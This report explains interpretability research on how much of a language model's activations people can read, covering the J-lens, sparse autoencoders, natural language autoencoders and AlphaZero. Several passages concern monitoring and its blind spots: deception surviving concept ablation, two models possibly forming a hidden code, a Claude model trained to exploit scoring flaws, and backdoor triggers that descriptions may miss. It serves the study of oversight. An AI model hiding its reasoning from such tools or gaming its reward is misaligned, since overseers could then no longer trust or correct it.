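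Gurnee and colleagues also split the vectors for these unspoken concepts into two parts. To get each concept's vector, they averaged the activations on prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. A combination of 25 J-lens vectors typically explained 10–15% of the concept's vector. On 90 questions, swapping the part they explained changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the pure J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the concept's J-lens coordinates were held fixed.

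The remainder therefore has more effect on reasoning than on naming a sport, but mostly through the J-space. The last 6% may come from reasoning that bypasses the J-space, or from related tokens that the researchers didn't hold fixed.

A model can also use one J-lens vector to answer several kinds of question. When the researchers swapped France for China, the same change produced the right answers for China's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for numbers.

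Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens reading. Claude may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent those numbers along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for "three" or "four". A failed swap could therefore mean either that the model handles a concept without words or that the J-lens reads it badly.

### What a model could say if someone asked

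The figure of under 10% describes an activation at one moment, and the contents of the J-space can change with the question asked. In one test, Claude read the same passage after two different questions. One asked for the next word, which had to be in the past tense. Claude chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared among the top J-lens readings for the passage. The other asked when the events took place, and "past" appeared while Claude was still reading.

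The team found the same pattern for dialect. When asked for the next word of a passage in British spelling, Claude continued with "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no points in the J-lens readings for the passage. The name appeared at several points when Claude was asked to identify the dialect, although Claude needed the information to answer either question.

Over many questions, a model can put more into words than its J-space holds at any one time. How much more is unknown, because Gurnee and colleagues tested only a few properties. For an overseer, a concept's absence from a J-lens reading is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

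### Phrases instead of words

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. Claude's vocabulary splits "blackmail" into pieces, so in a scenario about blackmail the J-lens shows "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. An extension, the template lens, covers longer words. To build it, the researchers had Claude write short passages that led up to each of about 12,700 words without using the word itself. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the ends of its passages, subtracted the overall average and corrected for the directions in which activations generally vary most.

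On questions with an unspoken step, the J-lens did much worse as the word for that step grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens relies on correlation and, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer too early.

A further extension, the oracle lens, uses whole phrases. The team trained a version of Haiku 4.5 to propose short phrases whose directions add up as closely as possible to a given activation. In the blackmail scenario, one of its phrases was "expose his affair and". On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that makes activations vary equally in every direction.

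This number isn't directly comparable with the 10% for single words, which comes from unscaled activations and excludes chance. But it does suggest that some of the activity not captured by single words can only be expressed in a phrase.

### How far the numbers depend on the method

Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of the limit *k* somewhat arbitrary. They used 16 vectors to split the concept vectors and 25 to split the unspoken steps. A larger *k* can only increase the share of variance that counts as verbal. Comparison with random directions supports stopping near 25, but that value is a median, and the true count varies between contexts.

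The J-lens finds almost no words in the early layers. Those layers may contain nothing the model could say, or they may contain such content in a form the J-lens can't read because they are furthest from the output. To look for a change without relying on the J-lens, the team gave the model blends of the starting vectors of two country names. The activation followed the proportions of the blend in the early layers, then settled on one country or the other from about 38% of the way through the model.

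Something in the model itself therefore changes at about the depth where J-lens readings become meaningful. This doesn't rule out earlier layers containing content that the model could put into words. Even in the middle layers, the researchers sometimes can't make sense of the top tokens.

Butlin and colleagues question whether the J-space is a single system. The J-lens picks out directions that influence the output, and it would do so even if they had little else in common and worked through separate mechanisms. They accept that some of the model's representations are available for both report and reasoning, but they want more evidence that these form a single system.

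Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there. These errors matter more when researchers change an activation than when they only read it, because an imprecise vector removes only part of the intended concept and disturbs something else. The swap experiments may therefore underestimate how much the model relies on the concepts.

Nanda is also less convinced by the finer claims about the J-space's structure, some of which may not hold for other models. Those claims include the estimates of 25 active directions and 10% of the variance, which Gurnee and colleagues measured on Claude.

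## Does a small share of the variance mean a small share of the work?

The part of an activation that represents the words Claude is disposed to say accounts for less than a tenth of the activation's variance, but a component's share of the variance need not match its share of the effect on the model's behavior. Experiments on trained networks show that a component with little variance can be responsible for most of a network's performance on a task, and that one with very high variance can carry almost no information.

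### An easy feature and a hard one

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about a string of bits. One question was easy because a weighted sum of the bits gives the answer, while the other was highly nonlinear. The network answered both without mistakes on new strings, and its output layer computes each answer in the same way, as a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. Yet the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance in that earlier layer, and the answer to the nonlinear one for about 5%.

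Simple features have more variance than complex ones partly because networks tend to learn them first, and features learned first end up with more variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard question before the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed but did not close. Features that are common in the training data also end up with more variance.

The other reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. Suppose a network must compute whether two bits differ. Network A has one unit for "only the first bit is on" and one for "only the second bit is on", and adds their outputs. Network B has one unit for "at least one bit is on" and one for "both bits are on", and subtracts the second unit's output from the first's.

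| Bits | Do they differ? | Units in network A | Units in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | No | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both networks always give the right answer. But A has the same activations for 0, 0 and 1, 1, and B has the same activations for 0, 1 and 1, 0, so no formula can convert the activations of one into those of the other. In each network, the answer explains only a third of the variance of the two units. If the task were to report the first bit, one unit would be enough, and the answer would explain all of that unit's variance. A larger network can mix both solutions, which spreads the hard feature over more dimensions.

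These differences make the standard tools misleading. In the network that learned both questions, the first few principal components separated the inputs by the easy answer but very little by the hard one. A regression that recovered the easy answer perfectly and missed the hard one entirely would lose only about 5 percentage points of explained variance. Researchers also compare networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both. By this measure, the network that learned both questions closely resembled one that had learned only the easy question and hardly resembled one that had learned only the hard question. Looking at single units was also misleading, because most of the units that carried information about the hard answer responded more to the easy one.

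Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image networks, so the effect is not limited to one toy model. Deception in a text is presumably a hard feature in this sense, and a fairly rare one, so we should expect it to account for little of the variance even in a model that relies on it.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

The hard feature accounted for little of the variance, but a simple probe could still detect it. It can be much harder to tell from visible patterns what a system is computing. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them.

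In a simplified version of an encryption scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, the secret key is 101. Encrypting a bit means adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 101 to it. Decrypting means dividing by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd (the bit was 1) or even (it was 0). One encryption of 1 is 1 + 4 + 37 × 101 = 3,742, and another is 1 + 6 + 58 × 101 = 5,865. Their sum is 9,607, which leaves an even remainder, 12, and so decrypts to 0, the correct answer to "do the two bits differ?" Their product leaves an odd remainder, 35, and so decrypts to 1, the correct answer to "are both bits 1?" Addition and multiplication are enough to build any logical calculation, provided the small random numbers don't grow too large along the way.

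Someone without the key would see one even number and one odd number, although both stand for 1. Almost all the variance in such numbers comes from the random multiples of 101, which don't affect the result.

With homomorphic encryption, a system can compute reliably with a concept that no linear probe would find. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that neural networks encrypt their activations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and similar computational demands may push trained networks towards simpler formats. The example shows only that a system may be using information even when we find no readable pattern.

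### A small component that later layers amplify

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to different directions by feeding in one vector at a time, all of equal length, and measuring the length of the output. In the middle layers, the output for J-lens vectors was roughly ten times as long as the median for random directions. The output for directions that individual neurons write to stayed close to that median.

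*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) proposes measuring a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. Suppose 7% of an activation's squared length lies in the J-space, and the next block makes that part ten times longer while leaving the length of the rest unchanged. If the total squared length starts at 1, the J-space part grows from 0.07 to 7 and the rest stays at 0.93, so the J-space now accounts for about 88% of the output's squared length. Real MLP blocks are nonlinear, and their response to one direction depends on what else is in the activation, so this calculation is only an illustration.

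To find out which of the model's abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token. The light, medium and heavy versions of this intervention covered different ranges of layers. The researchers left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words, to avoid simply deleting the answer.

The heavy version of the ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions, such as the one about the spider's legs, from nearly perfect to nearly zero. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment and grammar, and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. On translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and a simple cipher, it did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did with no ablation. Its accuracy on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working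 than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced what the J-space would otherwise have held.

The J-space's causal contribution therefore depends on the task. It accounts for nearly all of two-step reasoning and almost none of sentiment judgment, though part of this contrast may come from the experiment's design. The ablation spared the vectors for the ten most likely next words. In a classification task, those words probably include the possible answers, so the ablation would have left intact the vectors that the task needs most.

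### A huge component that carries little information

According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every transformer examined so far has a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These massive activations occur mostly at one token, usually the first, and hardly change between texts.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the huge activation values to a few early MLP blocks that strongly amplify any token aligned with a particular direction. Because layers add to the residual stream, these values persist through the middle of the model. Many attention heads then direct most of their attention to that token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, explain that this lets a head do almost nothing, because the token contributes very little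 to the head's output.

One such token can dominate the variance. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the first token's activation has length 100 while each of the others has length 1. The first activation's squared length is 10,000 and the others' squared lengths sum to 999, so the direction of the first activation holds at least 90.9% of the total. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

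An SAE can then score very high on explained variance while missing much of what lies outside the dominant direction. One of their SAEs reconstructed 99.96% of the variance in Qwen 2.5 7B but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Only about 0.11% of the total variance lies outside it, so missing a third of that lowers the score by only 0.04 percentage points.

A subspace's share of the variance can depend heavily on which tokens are included. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dominant direction held 97% of the variance when Delisle and Tan included the first token of each text, and 3% when they left it out. A concept subspace that held a tenth of the variance outside that direction would hold about 0.3% of the total in the first case and nearly 10% in the second, though its effect on the model would be the same. A low percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers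 treated outliers such as the first token.

Similarity scores have the same weakness. If two activations each have 999 coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1 and one coordinate that is 100 in both, their cosine similarity is about 0.91, even though the other 999 are unrelated. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) gives this explanation for why certain image tokens look alike across unrelated pictures.

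Salfati tested whether a model can run on only the directions with the most variance. In GPT-2, eight principal components held about 95% of the variance. Keeping only those eight in the middle blocks raised the model's perplexity from 47 to 3,441, making it as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3,441 equally likely tokens instead of 47. Even with 256 components and 99.9% of the variance, the perplexity was 145. In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the final block's output, compared with about 3% for two random subspaces of that size. The directions that best predict brain activity also differ from the main axes of variance.

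Massive activations carry little information about the text, but some models depend on them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting them to zero made some models much worse at predicting text and barely affected others. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who described the phenomenon in 2024, found that fixing the values at their averages did almost no harm even where zeroing them was disastrous, so these models need the values to be present but not to vary.

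Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are a by-product of training or serve a purpose. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers developed the same outliers inside that channel, which suggests they serve a purpose. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers avoided the usual outliers by choosing a different training algorithm.

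### Measuring the work itself

We therefore can't infer from percentages of variance that human concepts play only a minor role in a model, or that the rest of the variance is harmless. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers need to measure explained variance and behavioural effects separately.

Ablation measures effects on behaviour, but it needs a control, because deleting any large component can push an activation outside the range that later layers can handle. A drop in performance may therefore reflect the size of the change rather than its content. A fair control makes an equally large change with different content. Gurnee and colleagues used such controls when they asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness. Removing the J-space contents sharply reduced how much Claude talked about feelings and experience, while other changes of the same size left it near its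 usual level.

They also switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copy J-space contents from one token to another. Claude then reported an implanted thought in 9% of trials, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. Claude's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads, so the damage was fairly specific.

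Ablation can still mislead if the deleted feature is partly a product of the method. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much damage their deletion caused. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start. The SAE had rebuilt the dominant direction from several features whose parts outside that direction cancelled out. For example, it might represent the activation (10, 0) as (5, 3) + (5, −3). Deleting the first feature leaves (5, −3), which includes a −3 that was never in the activation. In four models, deleting only the parts of the top features outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the average damage caused by deleting the whole features.

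Training the SAE with the dominant direction removed largely solved the problem. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. Replacing a feature's value with another of its usual non-zero values, instead of with zero, was less reliable. With this method and the original training, the recurrence rate was 83% in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia 1.4B.

A well-controlled ablation can show that a component matters, but it can't rule out that others matter too. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to delete with tools that favour high-variance features. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of others that normally contribute. They recommend first listing what a system does, then checking how much of that behaviour the known features explain. In their small network, an auditor who knew only about the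 easy feature would soon notice that deleting it left the answers to the second question intact.

Researchers can't list everything a language model does, but they can apply the same check to one behaviour at a time. If a model still deceives users after researchers remove every active named concept, something outside those concepts is enough to produce the deception, however little of the variance it accounts for.

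## What is in the rest of the activation, and can anything read it?

Words that Claude is disposed to say account for less than a tenth of the variance in its activations. Most of what researchers have identified in the rest of the variance is familiar: grammar, page layout, the language a text is written in, and a second record of concepts that the model can also express in words. Overseers would have good reason to worry if the rest held only concepts that nobody could name.

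### Features that match no single word

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues sorted a million SAE features by how closely each one resembles a few words. They passed each feature's direction through the J-lens and computed the excess kurtosis of the resulting token scores, which is about zero if the scores follow a bell curve and large if a few tokens score far above the rest. One feature with an excess kurtosis of 20.9 had "limit" as its top word, in several spellings and languages, and responded to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane".

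Most features had much lower values, and the lowest mostly responded to syntax and bookkeeping. One (0.3) responded to the loop variable in code that counts down, another (0.5) to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third (0.3) to section headings in academic papers. Their top J-lens words were unrelated to what they responded to.

However, all three features can be described in plain English. They fall outside the J-space because no small set of words expresses them, but an overseer could quickly learn to recognise the first digit of a page range. The claim that such features dominate is based on reading examples. It is also about the number of dictionary entries, which is a poor guide to variance or causal effect because word-like features activate more strongly than average and, in the later middle layers, less often.

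The rest of the activation can't all be syntax, because more than 90% of the variance in Claude's vectors for concepts such as sports and countries also lies outside the J-space.

### Wrapping lines without a number

Suppose every line of a passage ends after about 46 characters. To continue the passage in the same format, a model has to keep track of how long each line is. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven such passages, each with three different tasks, and looked for numbers among the top three J-lens words at each token. They also swapped every J-lens count in the forties for the matching one in the sixties. The results for one passage were typical:

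| Task | Tokens with a number in the J-lens reading | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Line breaks in roughly the right place | No change |
| Say how long the line is | 20 | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | More than 20 | "F" | "S" |

Claude performs all three tasks well, so it evidently has information about line length in each. The count enters the J-space only when Claude has to state it or use it in a further step. The "F" is especially informative because Claude never writes the number itself in that task.

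The unchanged line breaks in the first row are weaker evidence than they seem, because the J-lens reading contained no number and so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude read passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in every task. The researchers swapped it for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it answered franc instead of peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Eight passages gave much the same pattern.

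So Claude must have a second record of the passage's language, which it uses to write and to spot intrusions. Another test shows that a simple probe can read such records. The researchers built probes for four properties (programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation) and removed each probe's J-space component, so that it could read only the rest of the activation. They then showed Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine it was Python. This raised "python" in the J-lens reading by several standard deviations but barely changed the probe's output, whereas real Python changed it strongly. Across the four properties, genuine examples shifted the probes' outputs by three to six standard deviations, while instructions to imagine the property shifted them by about one at most.

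In the reverse case, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. For these properties, the part of the activation outside the J-space records what the text is actually like, and an overseer with labelled examples can read it. An overseer using only the J-lens would miss it, or would see what Claude is imagining instead.

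### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

SAE features are one way to list the contents of an activation, but the list is incomplete. An SAE's reconstruction always differs from the original, and researchers call the missing part its error, or "dark matter". In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also found that SAEs with more features have less error, but along a curve that levels off above zero.

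Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the error consists of, using SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a single matrix that predicts the error from the activation. For example, suppose activations have three numbers and an SAE has learned nothing about the third. The error is then always the third number, and a matrix that copies this number and sets the other two to zero predicts it perfectly. But if the SAE sometimes confuses two similar features, the error depends on which feature it picked, and no fixed matrix can fully predict that.

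About half of the error was linearly predictable in this sense, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The researchers conclude that there are large subspaces that SAEs mostly fail to learn. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a weighted sum of the activation's numbers explaining 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Large SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as small ones.

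In the middle layers, enlarging the dictionary while keeping the number of active features fixed reduced only the predictable part of the SAE's error. For example, if an SAE misses 20% of the variance and half of that is predictable, a larger dictionary might cut the predictable half from 10% to 4%, but the other 10% would remain. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not account for everything in an activation.

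The error also contributes to the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model regained prediction accuracy roughly in proportion to that part's size. In this case, a part's share of the variance roughly matches its share of the causal effect, at least for predicting ordinary text.

Some of the dark matter consists of describable features that the first SAE missed. New SAEs, one trained on each part of the error from one Gemma model, rebuilt about 46% of the predictable part and 41% of the unpredictable part. A language model described the features from the predictable part slightly better, by about 5 percentage points. These gaps are small, so they are at best suggestive evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

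Delisle and Tan showed in 2026 that one dominant direction can inflate SAE scores like these. That direction is usually strongest at the first token, and Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every text, so their measurements should be less affected.

### How often do features resist description?

Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. One model is given the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. To test the description, a model given only that description predicts whether the feature is active in new texts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source system that automates both steps and introduces five new ways to score the descriptions.

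These methods score each description, so the proportion of features that "resist description" depends on the chosen cutoff. A low score can also have several causes. The describing model may have missed a pattern that a person would spot, the feature may mix two familiar concepts, or it may represent something people have no concept for. Only the third would be a concept foreign to people, and the score alone can't distinguish it from the other two.

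A high score can mislead too if the description fits only the strongest examples, as with the image classifier's "animal" dimension.

### Translating an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the whole activation in prose instead of dividing it into features. Nobody knows in advance what an activation represents, so researchers can't grade the description directly. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, explains that a second model instead tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

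Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for several Claude models. The method works as follows:

1. Take an activation from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give it to the verbaliser, a copy of the same model. The verbaliser's prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, and the activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of that token's usual vector. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all.
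3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, another copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. A learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into a guess at the original.
4. Measure the squared distance between the guess and the original.
5. Train the reconstructor to make better guesses, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to good ones.

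Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been trained on inputs with a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read a piece of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" where the text stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce this summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

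They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The preparation alone scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to 0.6 to 0.8.

Steps 1 to 5 don't require the text to mean anything to people, so the two models could have developed a private code, such as one that carries information in the order of the passages. To check, the researchers shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. But in early runs without the preparation, the text sometimes became gibberish while the FVE kept rising, and the researchers think enough further training could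 produce a hidden code.

### Does rebuilding 70% mean translating 70%?

An FVE of 0.7 is far above the J-space's share of less than a tenth, but it doesn't measure how much of an activation people can read.

The reconstructor is a language model, so it can infer much that the description doesn't mention. Suppose the original text breaks off in the middle of a book title, and the description quotes the last few words. From the quotation, the reconstructor will compute much of the same grammar and many of the same predictions as the original model did. The rebuilt activation will then contain this information, even though the description never states it. NLA descriptions do sometimes quote the original text word for word, though they are too short to copy all of it. The FVE therefore measures how much of an activation the reconstructor can regenerate from the description, which may be much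 more than a reader can learn from the description.

An NLA can also have a high FVE while missing something important. If 7% of an activation's variance lies in the J-space, the NLA could miss all of it and still reach an FVE of 0.93. The information an overseer wants may account for even less of the variance.

Tests on known information support this caution. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions contained facts that the activation should encode, such as a user's occupation, and results improved as the FVE rose. But on one test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% over training. It also had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet did best on four of the five tests. The models differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no reason to treat the FVE as a measure of translation quality.

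The oracle lens, which describes activations in short phrases, rebuilds considerably less of them than an NLA does. But its reconstructor learns a direction for each phrase in advance, then stays fixed, and can only output a weighted sum of those directions. Gurnee and colleagues expect this to make invented content less likely than in an NLA, where the two models adapt to each other. An overseer may have to choose between a description that covers more of the activation and one that is easier to trust.

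### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. In one example, the text discussed the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the description falsely stated that the text named a particular chronicle. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every checkable claim about the text from a set of descriptions and judge whether it was true. General claims about the topic were right more often than specific ones about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text.

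The training method may help explain why these errors persist. Mentioning the wrong Joseon chronicle still directs the reconstructor towards Korean history, so a false detail can make the reconstruction more accurate. Consistent with this, deleting a false but related claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Deleting a true claim damaged it most on average, but the results for single claims were too noisy to identify which ones were false. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

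Readers can reduce the problem by comparing the descriptions of neighbouring tokens' activations, because claims that recur across several of them are more likely to be true. But all these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can look up. Claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to test. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might infer them from the activation even if the original model never did.

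Two cases show how researchers can check such claims by other means. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the message mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers. At the same early tokens, the top 25 J-lens words in the layer they checked included nothing specific to Russian. The activations apparently contained an easily named idea in a form that the J-lens did not pick up.

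In the other case, Claude had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the altered couplets were garbled. The description had therefore captured something about the plan that Claude used.

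### Reading what Llama does not report

In July 2026, a researcher tested whether an NLA can read content that the model itself cannot report. The researcher used the NLA that Anthropic had released for Llama 3.3 70B and trained a J-lens for the same layer. They made vectors for 24 concepts, including elephants, secrecy and loneliness, using the same method as the Claude study. They then split each vector into a "J-side" and a remainder and scaled both parts to the original length. Finally, they added one part or the other to Llama's activations and asked Llama whether it noticed an injected thought.

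Llama named the concept in 80% of cases when the researcher injected the J-side, and in none when the researcher injected the remainder. The NLA descriptions named the concept every time in both conditions. Random vectors produced no such readings. In a separate test with weak injections into neutral text, the descriptions named the concept 46% of the time, and never without an injection.

The evidence for a boundary between content that a model can report and content that only another tool can read is weak, although this looks like a clear case of the second kind. The weakness comes partly from how the researcher chose the boundary. The first split put 200 directions on the J-side, and early results with six concepts seemed to fit the theory. With sixteen concepts, the results reversed, and Llama named the concept about half the time from the remainder and never from the J-side. The researcher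 then tried a range of sizes and selected 2,000 directions, where the contrast was cleanest. The researcher also changed the measure of success from the probability that Llama answered "yes" to whether it named the concept, because random directions on the J-side produced more "yes" than real concepts did. That was a good reason to change the measure, but the boundary still needs a test on new concepts because it was chosen for its clean result.

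The sample is also small. Even if Llama had failed on all 24 concepts, its true success rate could be as high as about 12%. In another test, the researcher combined the J-side of one concept with the remainder of another. Llama named a concept in only 3 of 12 trials. It named the J-side concept all three times, but if both concepts were equally likely, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

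A further problem is that the split doesn't use the J-space as the Claude study defines it. For Claude, the researchers chose the best 16 word directions separately for each concept. For Llama, the J-side was a fixed subspace, the same for every concept. Its share of the variance therefore has to be compared with the *k*/8,192 that a random subspace would capture in Llama's 8,192 dimensions:

| Directions on the J-side | Share of concept vectors' variance | Random subspace | Ratio |
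|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6% | 2.4% | 2.5 |
| 1,076 | 50% | 13% | 3.8 |
| 4,450 | 90% | 54% | 1.7 |

The J-side captures more than chance. But the 6% in the first row matches the 6–7% for Claude only by coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. The 2,000 directions span about a quarter of all dimensions, so they are not a small workspace. The figures also conflict. The researcher put 70% of the variance outside the 2,000 directions, which is impossible if 1,076 of them contain half of it.

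The remainder's effect on Llama's output also suggests that the line is in the wrong place. In neutral text, injecting the remainder made the concept's own word roughly a million to a billion times more likely, starting from a tiny probability. The remainder therefore strongly disposes the model to say the word, and the J-lens measures that disposition. The experiment on Claude, which held the J-lens coordinates fixed while changing everything else, is better evidence that reports depend on the J-space.

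The NLA result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. The remainder contained enough information to identify elephants or loneliness. Together with the probes that read tense and programming language outside Claude's J-space, this suggests that much of the unreported part of an activation is familiar content in a form the model can't readily report. However, researchers chose these concepts beforehand, and an experiment that injects "elephants" can't discover a concept that nobody thought to inject.

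### What remains unread

The NLAs for Claude leave between 20% and 40% of the variance unexplained, which is the part their reconstructor can't regenerate from a page of text. SAEs also leave an error, the part they can't express as a short sum of their features, and larger dictionaries don't remove it. What the two methods miss may or may not be the same. One could run an NLA on SAE errors to see whether anything recognisable turns up.

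An NLA sometimes misses content that a simpler tool can read. When the Llama researcher tried the line-length task, the J-lens showed the exact number of characters, but the NLA descriptions never did. The layer also affects what an NLA describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. An NLA for a layer just before the model's middle mentioned these flaws as a known phenomenon. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned the specific habits that resulted.

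Activations may also contain information that no verbaliser can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. An NLA might fail in the same way because its verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes.

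## Do models use concepts that people do not have?

Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders both leave part of an activation unexplained, and that part could contain concepts that people lack. But a representation can also baffle researchers for less dramatic reasons. It helps to distinguish five grades of illegibility:

1. A familiar concept in unfamiliar coordinates: the model represents something ordinary, such as elephants, in a form that one tool misses and another can read.
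2. A concept nobody looked for: people understand it as soon as someone points it out, like the feature for the first digit of a page range.
3. A concept that needs a long description: people could write the rule down, but it has too many parts to keep in mind.
4. A concept that experts can learn from examples: nobody can state the rule, but with practice people recognise new cases.
5. A concept with no human counterpart: neither explanation nor practice would let anyone grasp it.

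Only a concept with no human counterpart is permanently out of reach. The others are human-legible at some cost in tools, time or training.

### What AlphaZero's games contain

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a tree search explores the likely continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for chess concepts that grandmasters don't have. They write M for the machine's knowledge and H for human knowledge, so M − H is the knowledge that only the machine has.

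They first looked for evidence that M − H contains anything. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, recorded the activations, and counted the independent directions the activations span. They did the same for positions from grandmasters' games.

| | Board input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
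| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more dimensions than human games at layer 19 and 3% more at layer 23. At least 412 of the dimensions at layer 19 must therefore lie outside the span of the human games. At the input, AlphaZero's positions span slightly fewer dimensions than the human positions, so more varied boards don't explain the difference.

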